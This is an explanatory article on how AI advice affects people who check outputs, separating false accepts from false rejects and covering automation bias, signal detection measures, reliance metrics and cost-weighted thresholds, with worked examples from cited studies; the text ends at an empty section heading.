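# How wrong AI advice affects people checking outputs: false accepts and false rejects

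## The verification task and its two errors

A person checking an output can err by accepting a wrong one (a false accept) or rejecting a correct one (a false reject). An AI that approves a wrong output can lead the checker to accept it, and an AI that objects to a correct output can lead the checker to reject it. The two errors do different damage, but much of the research on AI advice reports only how well people did when the AI was right and when it was wrong, without separating false accepts from false rejects.

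In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied a simple case of the task, paying online raters to decide whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate. In one example, an answer about why some lakes are green mentions phosphorus and nitrogen, and the rater has to check the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae," which is accurate. In some versions of the experiment, the rater also saw the work of an AI fact-checker, which split the sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted what it found and gave an overall verdict, with a confidence percentage and a warning that the verdict could be incorrect. If the fact-checker judged the algae sentence "Inaccurate" and the rater followed it, the rater would reject a true sentence. If the chatbot had named lead and mercury instead, the sentence would be false,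 and a rater who followed a verdict of "Accurate" would accept it.

The *candidate output* is the thing under review, such as a sentence, a program, or the reading of a scan. An AI verdict that the candidate is correct is an *endorsement*, and a verdict that it is wrong is a *dispute*. A *false accept* happens when a person accepts a wrong candidate, and the false-accept rate is the share of wrong candidates that people accept. A *false reject* happens when a person rejects a correct candidate, and the false-reject rate is the share of correct candidates that people reject. Rating forms used in practice can offer more than two answers, which must be grouped to fit these definitions. Jain and colleagues also offered labels such as "Unsupported" and "Disputed", which they counted as "Inaccurate". They scored "Can't confidently assess" as an error whether or not the candidate was correct, so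 their error counts include abstentions.

### The eight cells

The candidate is correct or wrong, the AI endorses or disputes it, and the person accepts or rejects it. That makes eight combinations, and an experiment on electronic prescribing covers all eight. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students to prescribe from lists of medicines for invented patients. Every list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios, the software raised an alert only on the dangerous drug. In others, it gave no alert for the dangerous drug and raised one on a safe drug. The missing alert and the false alert were *planted errors*, wrong verdicts the experimenters inserted on purpose. In a third set, the software did no checking, and the students knew this.

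Here each prescription is a candidate output, an alert counts as a dispute, and silence from software that is supposed to be checking counts as an endorsement. In the table, bold marks the two errors that wrong advice encourages, and italics mark two that are easy to forget because the person makes them despite correct advice. Subtracting each error share from 100 per cent gives the corresponding share of right decisions.

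| Candidate output | AI verdict | Person | Outcome | Use of the advice | Share in Lyell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Endorses | Accepts | **False accept** | Follows wrong advice | 77.8% |
| Wrong | Endorses | Rejects | Right decision | Overrules wrong advice | 22.2% |
| Wrong | Disputes | Accepts | *False accept* | Overrules right advice | 8.3% |
| Wrong | Disputes | Rejects | Right decision | Follows right advice | 91.7% |
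| Correct | Endorses | Accepts | Right decision | Follows right advice | 94.7% |
| Correct | Endorses | Rejects | *False reject* | Overrules right advice | 5.3% |
| Correct | Disputes | Accepts | Right decision | Overrules wrong advice | 35.7% |
| Correct | Disputes | Rejects | **False reject** | Follows wrong advice | 64.3% |

The software accounts for only part of the 77.8 per cent. Students with no software support missed the dangerous drug in 49.1 per cent of scenarios and left out the safe comparison drug in 7.4 per cent. These figures are the *unaided baseline*, the error rates of comparable people on the same items without AI advice. The *AI-induced error* is the rise above that baseline when the AI's verdict is wrong, which is 28.7 percentage points for false accepts and 56.9 for false rejects. The software therefore raised the false-reject rate more, although false accepts had the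 higher raw rate. The two figures are probably not independent, however, because both planted errors fell in the same scenarios and a student busy with a false alert may have checked the other drugs less carefully.

The italic rows matter when someone counts errors without checking what the AI advised. In 8.3 per cent of the scenarios with correct support, students overrode a true alert and prescribed the dangerous drug. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on clinical judgment in nursing, describes how this can happen. A ward nurse receives her third sepsis alert of the night, after weeks of false ones, and dismisses it by reflex. If the alert is true, she has made a false accept of the claim that the patient is stable, even though the AI was right.

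### Over-reliance can produce either error

Writers on AI advice usually sort mistakes into *over-reliance*, which means following AI advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance*, which means failing to follow it when it is right. Each term covers one false accept and one false reject, as the table shows, so neither term corresponds to a single type of error.

The standard coding scheme does not separate false accepts from false rejects. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and set out the scheme that such studies use. It also has eight rows, which record whether the person's first decision, the AI's advice and the person's final decision were each correct or incorrect. A rater who correctly judges the algae sentence accurate, then sees the verdict "Inaccurate" and switches, makes a false reject, coded as correct, incorrect, incorrect.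 A rater who doubts a false sentence, then sees "Accurate" and switches, makes a false accept but gets the same code. Thirteen of the 22 experiments reported over-reliance as a metric, and a reader cannot tell from the scheme alone which of the two errors such a figure contains.

Unlike the table above, the scheme includes whether the person changed their mind. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, someone who was wrong before seeing the advice and then agrees with a wrong AI counts as over-relying, even though the advice may have changed nothing. A table that included both the direction of the error and the first decision would need sixteen rows.

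Jain and colleagues adjust for the mistakes that raters would make without help, but only when measuring over-reliance. They define over-reliance as the extra mistakes that assisted raters make, compared with unassisted ones, where the AI is wrong. They define under-reliance as any mistake where the AI is right, with no baseline subtracted. On that definition they find under-reliance under every form of assistance, which is close to inevitable, since no group of raters would be right every time. Their results also pool the AI's two kinds of error, calling inaccurate sentences accurate and calling accurate ones inaccurate. On all the sentences that the AI misjudged, raters who saw only its search results and evidence were right 64.0 per cent of the time, against 61.5 per cent without help, a difference within the noise.

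The same confusion can get into the statistics. Signal detection theory, the usual mathematics for yes-or-no judgments, separates a judge's *sensitivity* (d′) from their *criterion* (c). In verification, sensitivity is how well someone tells correct candidates from wrong ones, and the criterion is their leaning towards accepting (negative c) or rejecting (positive c) candidates. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to the advice instead, so sensitivity is how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and a negative c means they are inclined to take it. A rater who copies every verdict of an AI that endorses half the candidates has an extreme criterion for taking advice, but may have no leaning towards accepting or rejecting candidates.

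### An AI that proposes and an AI that judges

In the fact-checking and prescribing experiments, the AI's role is only to judge a candidate answer. In many other settings, the AI proposes the answer and a person checks it. Proposing an answer counts as endorsing it, so the four rows of the table in which the AI disputes the candidate do not apply. In the other four, following wrong advice is always a false accept, and refusing right advice is always a false reject. This does not hold for an AI that judges, because it can also dispute a candidate.

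In *EduPanel* (2026), a panel of AI agents proposed ratings of teaching videos, and human experts said how far they agreed with each rating. The experimenters had falsified some of the ratings. The experts objected to 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings, which gives a false-accept rate of 56 per cent and a false-reject rate of 10 per cent. Some planted errors were false positives by the panel and others were false negatives, but an expert who let either kind stand made a false accept. The results also depend a good deal on what counts as rejecting. The experts revised their own ratings in 21 per cent of cases with a planted error and 17 per cent of cases without one, a much smaller gap than in their stated agreement.

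An AI can also propose more than one answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two candidate answers to a question. On items the model got right, this raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points over working alone; on items it got wrong, the gain of 5.3 points was not statistically significant. Because people in this setup choose an answer rather than simply pass or fail one, accuracy alone does not show whether a mistake came from adopting the model's wrong answer or from supplying a different wrong answer.

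Even when an AI's job is to judge, "the AI was wrong" can mean that it misread what it was checking or that its verdict was wrong. *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical pharmacist who should fill a bottle with medication X but mistakenly fills it with Z. A camera system then tries to identify the contents. If it misreads Z as X, it gives a green light, which is a wrong endorsement. If it misreads Z as Y, it raises a red flag, which is a correct dispute because the bottle does hold the wrong drug.

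In a test of this difference, 35 students matched rotated three-dimensional shapes. Each student picked a shape, saw which object the AI took it to be, and then declared the choice right or wrong. When the choice was wrong, students ended up correctly declaring it wrong 62.7 per cent of the time if the AI mistook the shape for an unrelated object, but only 24.2 per cent of the time if the AI mistook it for the target. The gap is large, although the second figure rests on little data, since at most about six of each student's sixty trials could produce this case and four students never met it. A study that counted both cases as "AI wrong" would average results from trials where the AI correctly disputed the student's choice with results from trials where it wrongly endorsed it.

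### Scans, alarms and other detection tasks

Much of the older evidence comes from people searching for something, such as a tumour, a fault or an aircraft on a collision course. These tasks fit the scheme once we state the claim being checked. If the candidate is "this scan is normal", an AI mark on the scan is a dispute, a missed cancer is a false accept, and recalling a healthy patient for further tests is a false reject.

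Radiologists would call the missed cancer a false negative and the needless recall a false positive. Readers most often get confused by these terms because either class can be labeled "positive". In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), which concerns AI systems that grade work against a list of criteria, the positive class is "unmet", so a false positive is an *over-rejection*. If the positive class were "met", a false positive would be an over-acceptance. Some writers also use the acceptance terms for the machine's own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a "false acceptance" occurs when an AI verifier endorses an incorrect candidate, though a person may still overrule the verifier.

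A tool's advice is harder to interpret when it flags nothing. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) discusses a tool that puts prompts on suspicious areas of mammograms. Its designers meant the prompts only as alerts, so a reader who had already decided to recall a patient was not supposed to drop the recall because no prompt appeared. A reader could still treat the absence of a prompt as an all-clear. The students in the prescribing experiment had even less information for interpreting the absence of a warning, since nobody told them which kinds of error the software covered.

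A study must also specify how much of the output counts as one candidate. Every list in that experiment contained a dangerous drug, so if the whole list were the candidate, a false alert on a safe drug would count as a correct dispute of a faulty list. The alert counts as a wrong dispute only if each prescription is a separate candidate.

Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "over-reliance" because it assumes a cause for the reader's error. A tool tuned to catch more targets usually produces more false prompts as well. (The threshold at which an AI switches from endorsing to disputing is its *operating point*, and moving it trades one kind of wrong verdict for the other.) Readers spend time and attention on each false prompt, and may then fail to finish searching the image. If they miss a cancer as a result, the tool contributed to that false accept, but the reader was not following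 its advice. This can happen even when the tool's advice on the case was correct.

Shifting towards the AI's verdict can be correct. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, set out the standard result for a person with an imperfect but informative alarm. An alarm raises the probability of a fault and silence lowers it, so the person should require less evidence to declare a fault after an alarm and more after silence. Someone who does this properly will still make some false rejects after false alarms and some false accepts when the alarm misses a fault.

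### Where the vocabulary comes from

The terms "false accept" and "false reject" come from automated identity checking, where designers of access control systems counted how often a system admitted an impostor and how often it turned away an authorised person. In the United States, the National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines on Evaluation of Techniques for Automated Personal Identification* (1977) gave federal bodies criteria for judging such systems. The current international standard for testing biometric systems, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting*, lists both error rates. What the terms mean depends on the claim being checked. The trade publication Biometric Update points out that a person who truthfully says they are *not* yet in a database will be rejected if the system falsely matches them to someone who is. In the verification task, a person rather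 than the machine decides whether to accept, and does so with the machine's verdict in view.

Research on automation in cockpits and hospitals supplied the other pair of terms, omission error and commission error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the definitions by Mosier and colleagues. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, and a commission error is inappropriately following an automated directive. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, measured both in 80 undergraduates doing a simulated flight task. The aid failed to report six events out of a hundred. People with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, while people who had never had an aid missed 0.18. On six further occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Participants followed it 3.92 times on average,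 even though they knew the instruments were fully accurate.

If the candidate is "nothing needs doing", an omission error is a false accept, and a commission error that follows a false alarm is a false reject. Alberdi and colleagues link omission errors to undue reliance on silence and commission errors to undue compliance with warnings. The terms match only partly, because a commission error means following any wrong directive, and if the directive itself is the candidate, following it is a false accept. Skitka had no unaided baseline for commission errors, since people without an aid have no directive to follow. False rejects can occur without AI, so they can have an unaided baseline. For example, the students who prescribed without software support left out a safe drug in 7.4 per cent of scenarios.

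## Measuring how the errors split

In an invented case, people check 1,000 outputs, 800 correct and 200 wrong, and see an AI's verdict on each. The AI endorses 90 per cent of the correct outputs and 30 per cent of the wrong ones.

| Candidate output | AI verdict | Number | Share people accept | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Endorses | 720 | 95% | 684 | 36 |
| Correct | Disputes | 80 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
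| Wrong | Endorses | 60 | 70% | 42 | 18 |
| Wrong | Disputes | 140 | 15% | 21 | 119 |

People accept 63 of the 200 wrong candidates, a false-accept rate of 31.5 per cent. They reject 76 of the 800 correct ones, a false-reject rate of 9.5 per cent. Each rate is the sum of a part where the AI endorsed the candidate and a part where it disputed it. If P(x | y) is the share of y for which x holds, then:

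False-accept rate = P(endorsed | wrong) × P(accepted | wrong, endorsed) + P(disputed | wrong) × P(accepted | wrong, disputed) = 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.210 + 0.105 = 0.315

False-reject rate = P(disputed | correct) × P(rejected | correct, disputed) + P(endorsed | correct) × P(rejected | correct, endorsed) = 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.050 + 0.045 = 0.095

In each product, the first factor describes the AI and the second describes the people, so a shift in either can change the rate. If the AI endorsed half of the wrong candidates and people responded to its verdicts as before, the false-accept rate would rise to 42.5 per cent.

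The 42 false accepts in which the AI endorsed the wrong candidate make up 70 per cent of the wrong candidates that the AI endorsed, 67 per cent of all false accepts, and 21 per cent of all wrong candidates. The 70 per cent figure measures how often people accept a wrong candidate when the AI endorses it. The 21 per cent figure measures how many percentage points these cases contribute to the overall false-accept rate.

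### Subtracting the unaided baseline

Without the AI, people in this example accept 85 per cent of the correct candidates and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. They make 80 false accepts and 120 false rejects, so the AI reduces both errors overall. It still causes some errors of each kind, which the totals hide. Subtracting the unaided error rates from the error rates on the candidates that the AI misjudged gives the AI-induced errors:

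AI-induced false accepts = 70% − 40% = 30 percentage points

AI-induced false rejects = 50% − 15% = 35 percentage points

Of the 42 false accepts that followed a wrong endorsement, 24 would have happened without the AI and 18 are due to it. Of the 40 false rejects that followed a wrong dispute, 12 would have happened without the AI and 28 are due to it. When the AI's verdict is right, it prevents 35 false accepts and 72 false rejects. The totals with the AI are 80 + 18 − 35 = 63 false accepts and 120 + 28 − 72 = 76 false rejects.

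This calculation assumes that unaided people do equally well on the candidates the AI misjudges and on the rest. That may be false, since people may miss the same flaws as the AI. In the ten datasets behind *Beyond AI advice*, people working alone tended to make the same choice as the AI when the AI was wrong. Suppose unaided people accepted 33 of the 60 wrong candidates that the AI endorses and 47 of the other 140. They would still make 80 false accepts in total, but their baseline on the 60 would be 55 per cent, and the AI-induced error would fall from 30 points to 15. Using an average baseline for all the wrong candidates can therefore double the estimate of AI-induced error.

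### Sensitivity and criterion

Error rates alone do not show whether an AI improves people's sensitivity or only shifts their criterion. Signal detection theory separates the two by assuming that each candidate gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is correct, and that the judge accepts when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence from correct candidates and the evidence from wrong candidates form two overlapping bell curves. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines them, d′ is the distance between the curves in units of their spread, and c is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. If H is the acceptance rate for correct candidates and F the acceptance rate for wrong ones, then:

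d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. F is the false-accept rate, and H is one minus the false-reject rate. For people with the AI, z(0.905) is 1.31 and z(0.315) is −0.48, which gives a d′ of 1.79 and a c of −0.41.

| Judge | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the AI | 90.5% | 31.5% | 1.79 | −0.41 | 86.1% |
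| AI alone | 90.0% | 30.0% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 86.0% |
| Unaided people | 85.0% | 40.0% | 1.29 | −0.39 | 80.0% |

With the AI, people distinguish correct from wrong candidates much better than they do alone, but no better than the AI does by itself. Their accuracy is slightly higher than the AI's, even though their d′ is slightly lower, because they lean slightly more towards accepting, which raises accuracy when most candidates are correct. Someone who accepted all 1,000 candidates without looking would be right 80 per cent of the time, as often as the unaided people. *GeoContext* (2026), a test of whether AI models that read images can check claims about location, avoids raw accuracy for this reason. A model that always answers "no" gets every false claim right, so its overall score depends on how many false claims the testers include.

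The three values of c are close together, but the AI's verdicts still affect people strongly. Among the candidates that the AI endorses, people have a d′ of 1.12 and a c of −1.08. Among those it disputes, they have a d′ of 1.04 and a c of +0.52. The verdict shifts their threshold considerably, while their own ability to distinguish candidates within each group stays about the same and is lower than the d′ of 1.29 they achieve unaided. In real data, such a drop could mean that people examine candidates less carefully once they have a verdict, or that the candidates within each group are harder to tell apart.

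The sign of c depends on which response a study treats as positive. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which language models review recommendations, treats rejecting as the positive response. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so the −0.41 above becomes +0.41. The paper explains its terms with a hit rate of 99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 58 per cent, which mean a false-accept rate of 1 per cent and a false-reject rate of 58 per cent. A judge with both rates would have a d′ of 2.12, higher than anyone in the table, but would reject most of the correct candidates. Reporting d′ without c or the two error rates could therefore make an almost unusable checker look excellent.

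The formulas fail when a participant accepts all or none of the candidates of one kind, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of trials. Someone who accepts none of ten wrong candidates then gets an F of 0.5/11, or 4.5 per cent. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this remedy to people guessing whether their teammates are AI, and measures the leaning with β instead of c. Since β = e^(c·d′), a β below 1 corresponds to a negative c.

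The formulas also assume that both bell curves have the same spread, which ratings can test but simple accept-or-reject decisions cannot. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026), reviewers rated pairs of faces from −3 (certainly different people) to 3 (certainly the same person). The researchers could place the cut between "different" and "same" at six points on this scale and calculate d′ and c at each. Equal spreads should give about the same d′ at every cut. The researchers also describe a measure of sensitivity that does not depend on a cut, the area under the curve that plots true-positive against false-positive rates.

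### Judging the advice instead of the candidate

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying signal detection theory to people who oversee AI outputs. In this framework, sensitivity is their ability to detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report them. When an AI judges a candidate it did not produce, detecting the AI's errors is a different task from detecting wrong candidates.

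*Beyond AI advice* builds on this work and calls following right advice a hit and following wrong advice a false alarm. In the worked example, the AI is right about 860 candidates, and people follow it on 803 of them, or 93.4 per cent. It is wrong about 140, and they follow it on 82, or 58.6 per cent. These rates give a d′ of 1.29 and a c of −0.86, which is a strong leaning towards taking advice. (It is a coincidence that this d′ matches the unaided people's d′ for judging candidates.)

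The 82 cases of following wrong advice consist of 42 false accepts and 40 false rejects, but other mixtures would produce the same total. Suppose people accepted all 60 wrong candidates that the AI endorsed and rejected 22 of the 80 correct candidates that it disputed. Their false-accept rate would be 40.5 per cent and their false-reject rate 7.3 per cent. If they instead accepted 10 of the 60 and rejected 72 of the 80, the rates would be 15.5 and 13.5 per cent. The advice-based d′, the advice-based c and the overall accuracy are the same for all three mixtures.

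*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) gives a related breakdown for studies in which people see the advice from the start. Final accuracy is the share of decisions in which people follow right advice plus the share in which they override wrong advice, which here is 80.3 + 5.8 = 86.1 per cent. The AI's own accuracy is the share in which people follow right advice plus the share in which they override right advice, or 80.3 + 5.7 = 86.0 per cent. People override the AI 115 times, 58 times rightly and 57 times wrongly, for a net gain of one correct decision.

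The breakdown also shows why we can't tell much about how well people rely on AI from how often they follow it. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI gets seven of ten recommendations right and a person follows seven. If the person follows the seven right ones and overrides the rest, all ten decisions are correct. If they follow all three wrong recommendations and four right ones, only four decisions are correct. But the breakdown also groups together advice that wrongly favors accepting an output and advice that wrongly favors rejecting one.

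Studies often report how often people override incorrect advice without separating false accepts from false rejects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent of the time with them, which is not a reliable difference. Even if a pooled rate like this stayed the same, one kind of error could have become more common and the other less common.

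### Measures based on changed answers

Someone who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They use two measures, both restricted to cases in which the first answer and the advice differ:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

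Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

RAIR and RSR both equal 1 for someone who always resolves the disagreement correctly, but they can move in opposite directions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue. Participants used one AI trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and another trained mostly on dengue, and saw 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each. Average RAIR was 0.55 with the balanced AI and 0.12 with the dengue-heavy one, while average RSR was 0.58 with the balanced AI and 0.75 with the dengue-heavy one. People resisted the dengue-heavy AI's wrong advice more often, but they also ignored nearly all of its right advice when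 their own first answer was wrong.

To apply these measures to the worked example, we assume that people's first answers match those of the unaided group and that people change their answers only towards the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* makes a similar inference for experiments that recorded no first answers. For each case, it divides the shift towards the AI's answer by the share of the unaided group who disagreed with the AI, and sets the result to zero if people moved away from the AI's answer.

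| AI verdict | First answer differs | Switches to the AI's answer | Share switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly endorses | 108 | 72 | 66.7% |
| Rightly disputes | 56 | 35 | 62.5% |
| Wrongly endorses | 36 | 18 | 50.0% |
| Wrongly disputes | 68 | 28 | 41.2% |

RAIR is 107/164, or 65.2 per cent, and RSR is 58/104, or 55.8 per cent. The 46 switches to a wrong answer are the 18 false accepts and 28 false rejects attributed to the AI by comparison with the unaided baseline. RSR combines the two types of error.

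Both measures leave out all cases in which the person and the AI agree at the outset. In the example, these cases include 24 false accepts and 12 false rejects, so both measures omit more than half of the 42 false accepts that the AI endorsed. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whether a person whose answer never changed relied on the AI or on themselves. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion may hide harm. Someone inclined to accept a wrong program might have run one more test if the AI had not endorsed it. Their answer would be the same before and after the advice, so neither measure would show an effect.

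Other classification schemes do count these cases, in which the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong. Such cases count as over-reliance in the traditional view and as "detrimental reliance" in a view that Raees and Papangelis attribute to Cabitza and colleagues. They have no label in the view behind RAIR and RSR. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten report RAIR and nine report RSR, so the omission affects a good part of the recent literature.

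In a task with two possible answers, the hit rate (HR) in *Beyond AI advice* is the same quantity as RAIR, and its false-alarm rate (FAR) is 1 − RSR, because it too counts only initial disagreements. If h is the accuracy of people's first answers and a is the AI's accuracy, its formula for the accuracy of the final decisions is:

Team accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − FAR) + (1 − h)a × HR

The formula's terms cover cases where both are right, where the person is right and resists wrong advice, and where the person is wrong and takes right advice. With h = 0.80, a = 0.86, HR = 0.652 and FAR = 0.442, the formula gives 86.3 per cent, compared with the true 86.1. The difference arises because the formula pools correct and incorrect candidates. People and the AI both do better on correct candidates, so they are right together more often than the product ha implies.

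Applying the formula separately to each kind of candidate removes the discrepancy. For the 200 wrong candidates, h is 0.60, a is 0.70, HR is 0.625 and FAR is 0.50. The formula then gives an accuracy of 68.5 per cent, or a false-accept rate of 31.5 per cent. For the 800 correct candidates, it gives an accuracy of 90.5 per cent, or a false-reject rate of 9.5 per cent. The pooled version cannot recover either rate because its a and FAR both combine wrong endorsements with wrong disputes.

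This matters most when an AI errs mainly in one direction. *Beyond AI advice* includes data from an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 checked news headlines. The model identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but it was unsure about 65 per cent of the true ones and called another 20 per cent false. If "unsure" counts as wrong, its accuracy is 52 per cent. Coin-flipping would be about as accurate, but its errors would be spread evenly over true and false headlines.

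In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that accepting wrong advice is not always over-reliance. They point out that when a human-AI team does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on the AI too little, yet under the usual definition the team's losses are often attributed to over-reliance. They define reliance as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person, and over-reliance as following it more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would.

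In the worked example, people follow the AI in 153 of 268 disagreements, or 57 per cent. When the person first rejects a candidate and the AI endorses it, the AI is right in 108 of 144 cases. When the person first accepts a candidate and the AI disputes it, the AI is right in only 56 of 124. A rational decision-maker who knew only the person's first answer, the AI's verdict and how often the AI is right for each combination would therefore be most accurate by following every endorsement and ignoring every dispute. That would mean following the AI in 54 per cent of disagreements and making 872 correct decisions, compared with the 861 people made.

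Guo and colleagues split such a shortfall into two losses, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and one from choosing badly when to follow it. Here, about one of the 11 lost decisions comes from following the AI too often, and the other ten come from choosing badly when to follow it. But the policy that recovers the lost decisions accepts 116 of the 200 wrong candidates and rejects only 12 of the 800 correct ones, so it is best only if a false accept and a false reject do equal harm.

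### Rates that depend on the mix of candidates

People who use checked outputs often want to know what share of the accepted ones are wrong. In the worked example, this is 63 of 787, or 8.0 per cent. It differs from the false-accept rate because it is a share of everything accepted, and it depends on the *prevalence* of wrong candidates, meaning their share of everything checked. If p is that prevalence, then:

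Share of accepted candidates that are wrong = pF ÷ [pF + (1 − p)H]

The next table changes only the prevalence and holds H and F at 90.5 and 31.5 per cent.

| Prevalence of wrong candidates | False-accept rate | Share of accepted that are wrong | False-reject rate | Share of rejected that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.5% | 1.8% | 9.5% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 31.5% | 8.0% | 9.5% | 35.7% |
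| 50% | 31.5% | 25.8% | 9.5% | 12.2% |

When wrong candidates are rare, almost everything people accept is correct, even though they let through nearly a third of the wrong ones. Most of the candidates they reject are also correct. Making wrong candidates rarer does not by itself change H and F, but both may shift in practice if people or the AI behave differently when errors are rare.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI's verdicts. von Felten and colleagues cite a standard example from breast screening, in which 1 per cent of women have cancer, and the mammogram detects 80 per cent of cancers and clears 90 per cent of healthy women. Only about 7 per cent of the women who test positive have cancer. Physicians often get this figure wrong, for instance by giving the 80 per cent detection rate instead. If the candidate is "this woman is healthy", a positive result counts as a dispute, and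 about 93 per cent of disputes are wrong, although only 10 per cent of healthy women test positive.

In an experiment where half the candidates are wrong, a quarter of accepted outputs can therefore be wrong. With the same people and the same AI, fewer than 2 per cent of accepted outputs would be wrong in a workplace where one candidate in twenty is wrong. A reader who has H and F can calculate this share for any prevalence of wrong candidates. Working back from the share to the false-accept rate requires both the prevalence and the proportion of outputs people accepted.

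## What each error costs and where to set the threshold

A false accept and a false reject rarely do equal harm, so a person checking an output has to weigh how likely it is to be correct against what each mistake would cost. If p is the probability that the candidate is correct, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false accept. Rejecting it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a false reject. Accepting is therefore cheaper when:

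p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of a false accept ÷ cost of a false reject

The left side is the odds that the candidate is correct, and the right side is the *cost ratio*. If a false accept does ten times as much harm as a false reject, the person should accept only when the odds exceed 10, which means a probability above about 91 per cent. If both errors do equal harm, the person should accept any candidate that is more likely correct than not.

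The cost of an error is the difference between the payoffs from the right and wrong decisions about the same candidate. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer write the rule with four payoffs, one for each kind of right and wrong decision. The cost of a false accept is then the payoff from rejecting a wrong candidate minus the payoff from accepting it. If a company pays a bonus for catching a faulty program, the bonus adds to the cost of accepting one.

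### One cut-off for each verdict

In the worked example, 800 candidates are correct and 200 are wrong, so the odds that a candidate is correct are 4 to 1 before it is endorsed or disputed. An endorsement is three times as likely for a correct candidate (90 per cent) as for a wrong one (30 per cent). Multiplying the odds by this *likelihood ratio* of 3 raises them to 12 to 1. A dispute has a likelihood ratio of 10/70, or one seventh, and lowers the odds to 0.57 to 1.

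The person's own evidence, such as the result of a test run, also has a likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds again if that evidence does not overlap with the AI's. The person should accept only if this likelihood ratio exceeds the cost ratio divided by the odds before their own evidence is counted.

| AI verdict | Odds that the candidate is correct | Own evidence needed at a cost ratio of 1 | Own evidence needed at a cost ratio of 10 |
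|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Endorses | 12 | 0.083 | 0.83 |
| Disputes | 0.57 | 1.75 | 17.5 |

At a cost ratio of 10, someone who has seen an endorsement can accept the candidate even if their own evidence counts slightly against it. After a dispute, they need evidence that is 17.5 times as likely for a correct candidate as for a wrong one. Douer and Meyer credit Robinson and Sorkin (1985) with the idea of separate cut-offs.

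### Pricing the worked example

The next table sets the cost of a false reject at 1 and the cost of a false accept at 10.

| Arrangement | False accepts | False rejects | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 80 | 120 | 200 | 920 |
| AI alone | 60 | 80 | 140 | 680 |
| People with the AI | 63 | 76 | 139 | 706 |
| Follow endorsements, ignore disputes | 116 | 12 | 128 | 1,172 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

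People with the AI make one error fewer than the AI alone, with three more false accepts and four fewer false rejects. If a false accept costs r times as much as a false reject, the team's errors cost 63r + 76 and the AI's cost 60r + 80. The two totals are equal when r is 4/3. Above that ratio, the team costs more despite making fewer errors, and when r is 10 it costs 26 more. Following every endorsement and ignoring every dispute produces the fewest errors but the highest cost in the table.

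Unaided people's errors also have a higher total cost than rejecting everything would. The odds of 4 are well below the 10 that the cost ratio requires, so these people accept far too readily for the stakes. We can estimate the cost of this bias using the bell curves of signal detection theory. If unaided people with the same sensitivity (a d′ of 1.29) accepted only on evidence with a likelihood ratio above 2.5, they would make about 18 false accepts and 421 false rejects. The total cost would be about 600, which is less than the present team's cost with the AI's help. If they had the AI and used both cut-offs, they would make about 19 false accepts and 231 false rejects, at a cost of about 420. These figures are ideal because they assume that people can hold a cut-off exactly and that their evidence does not overlap with the AI's.

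### Setting the AI's threshold for the team

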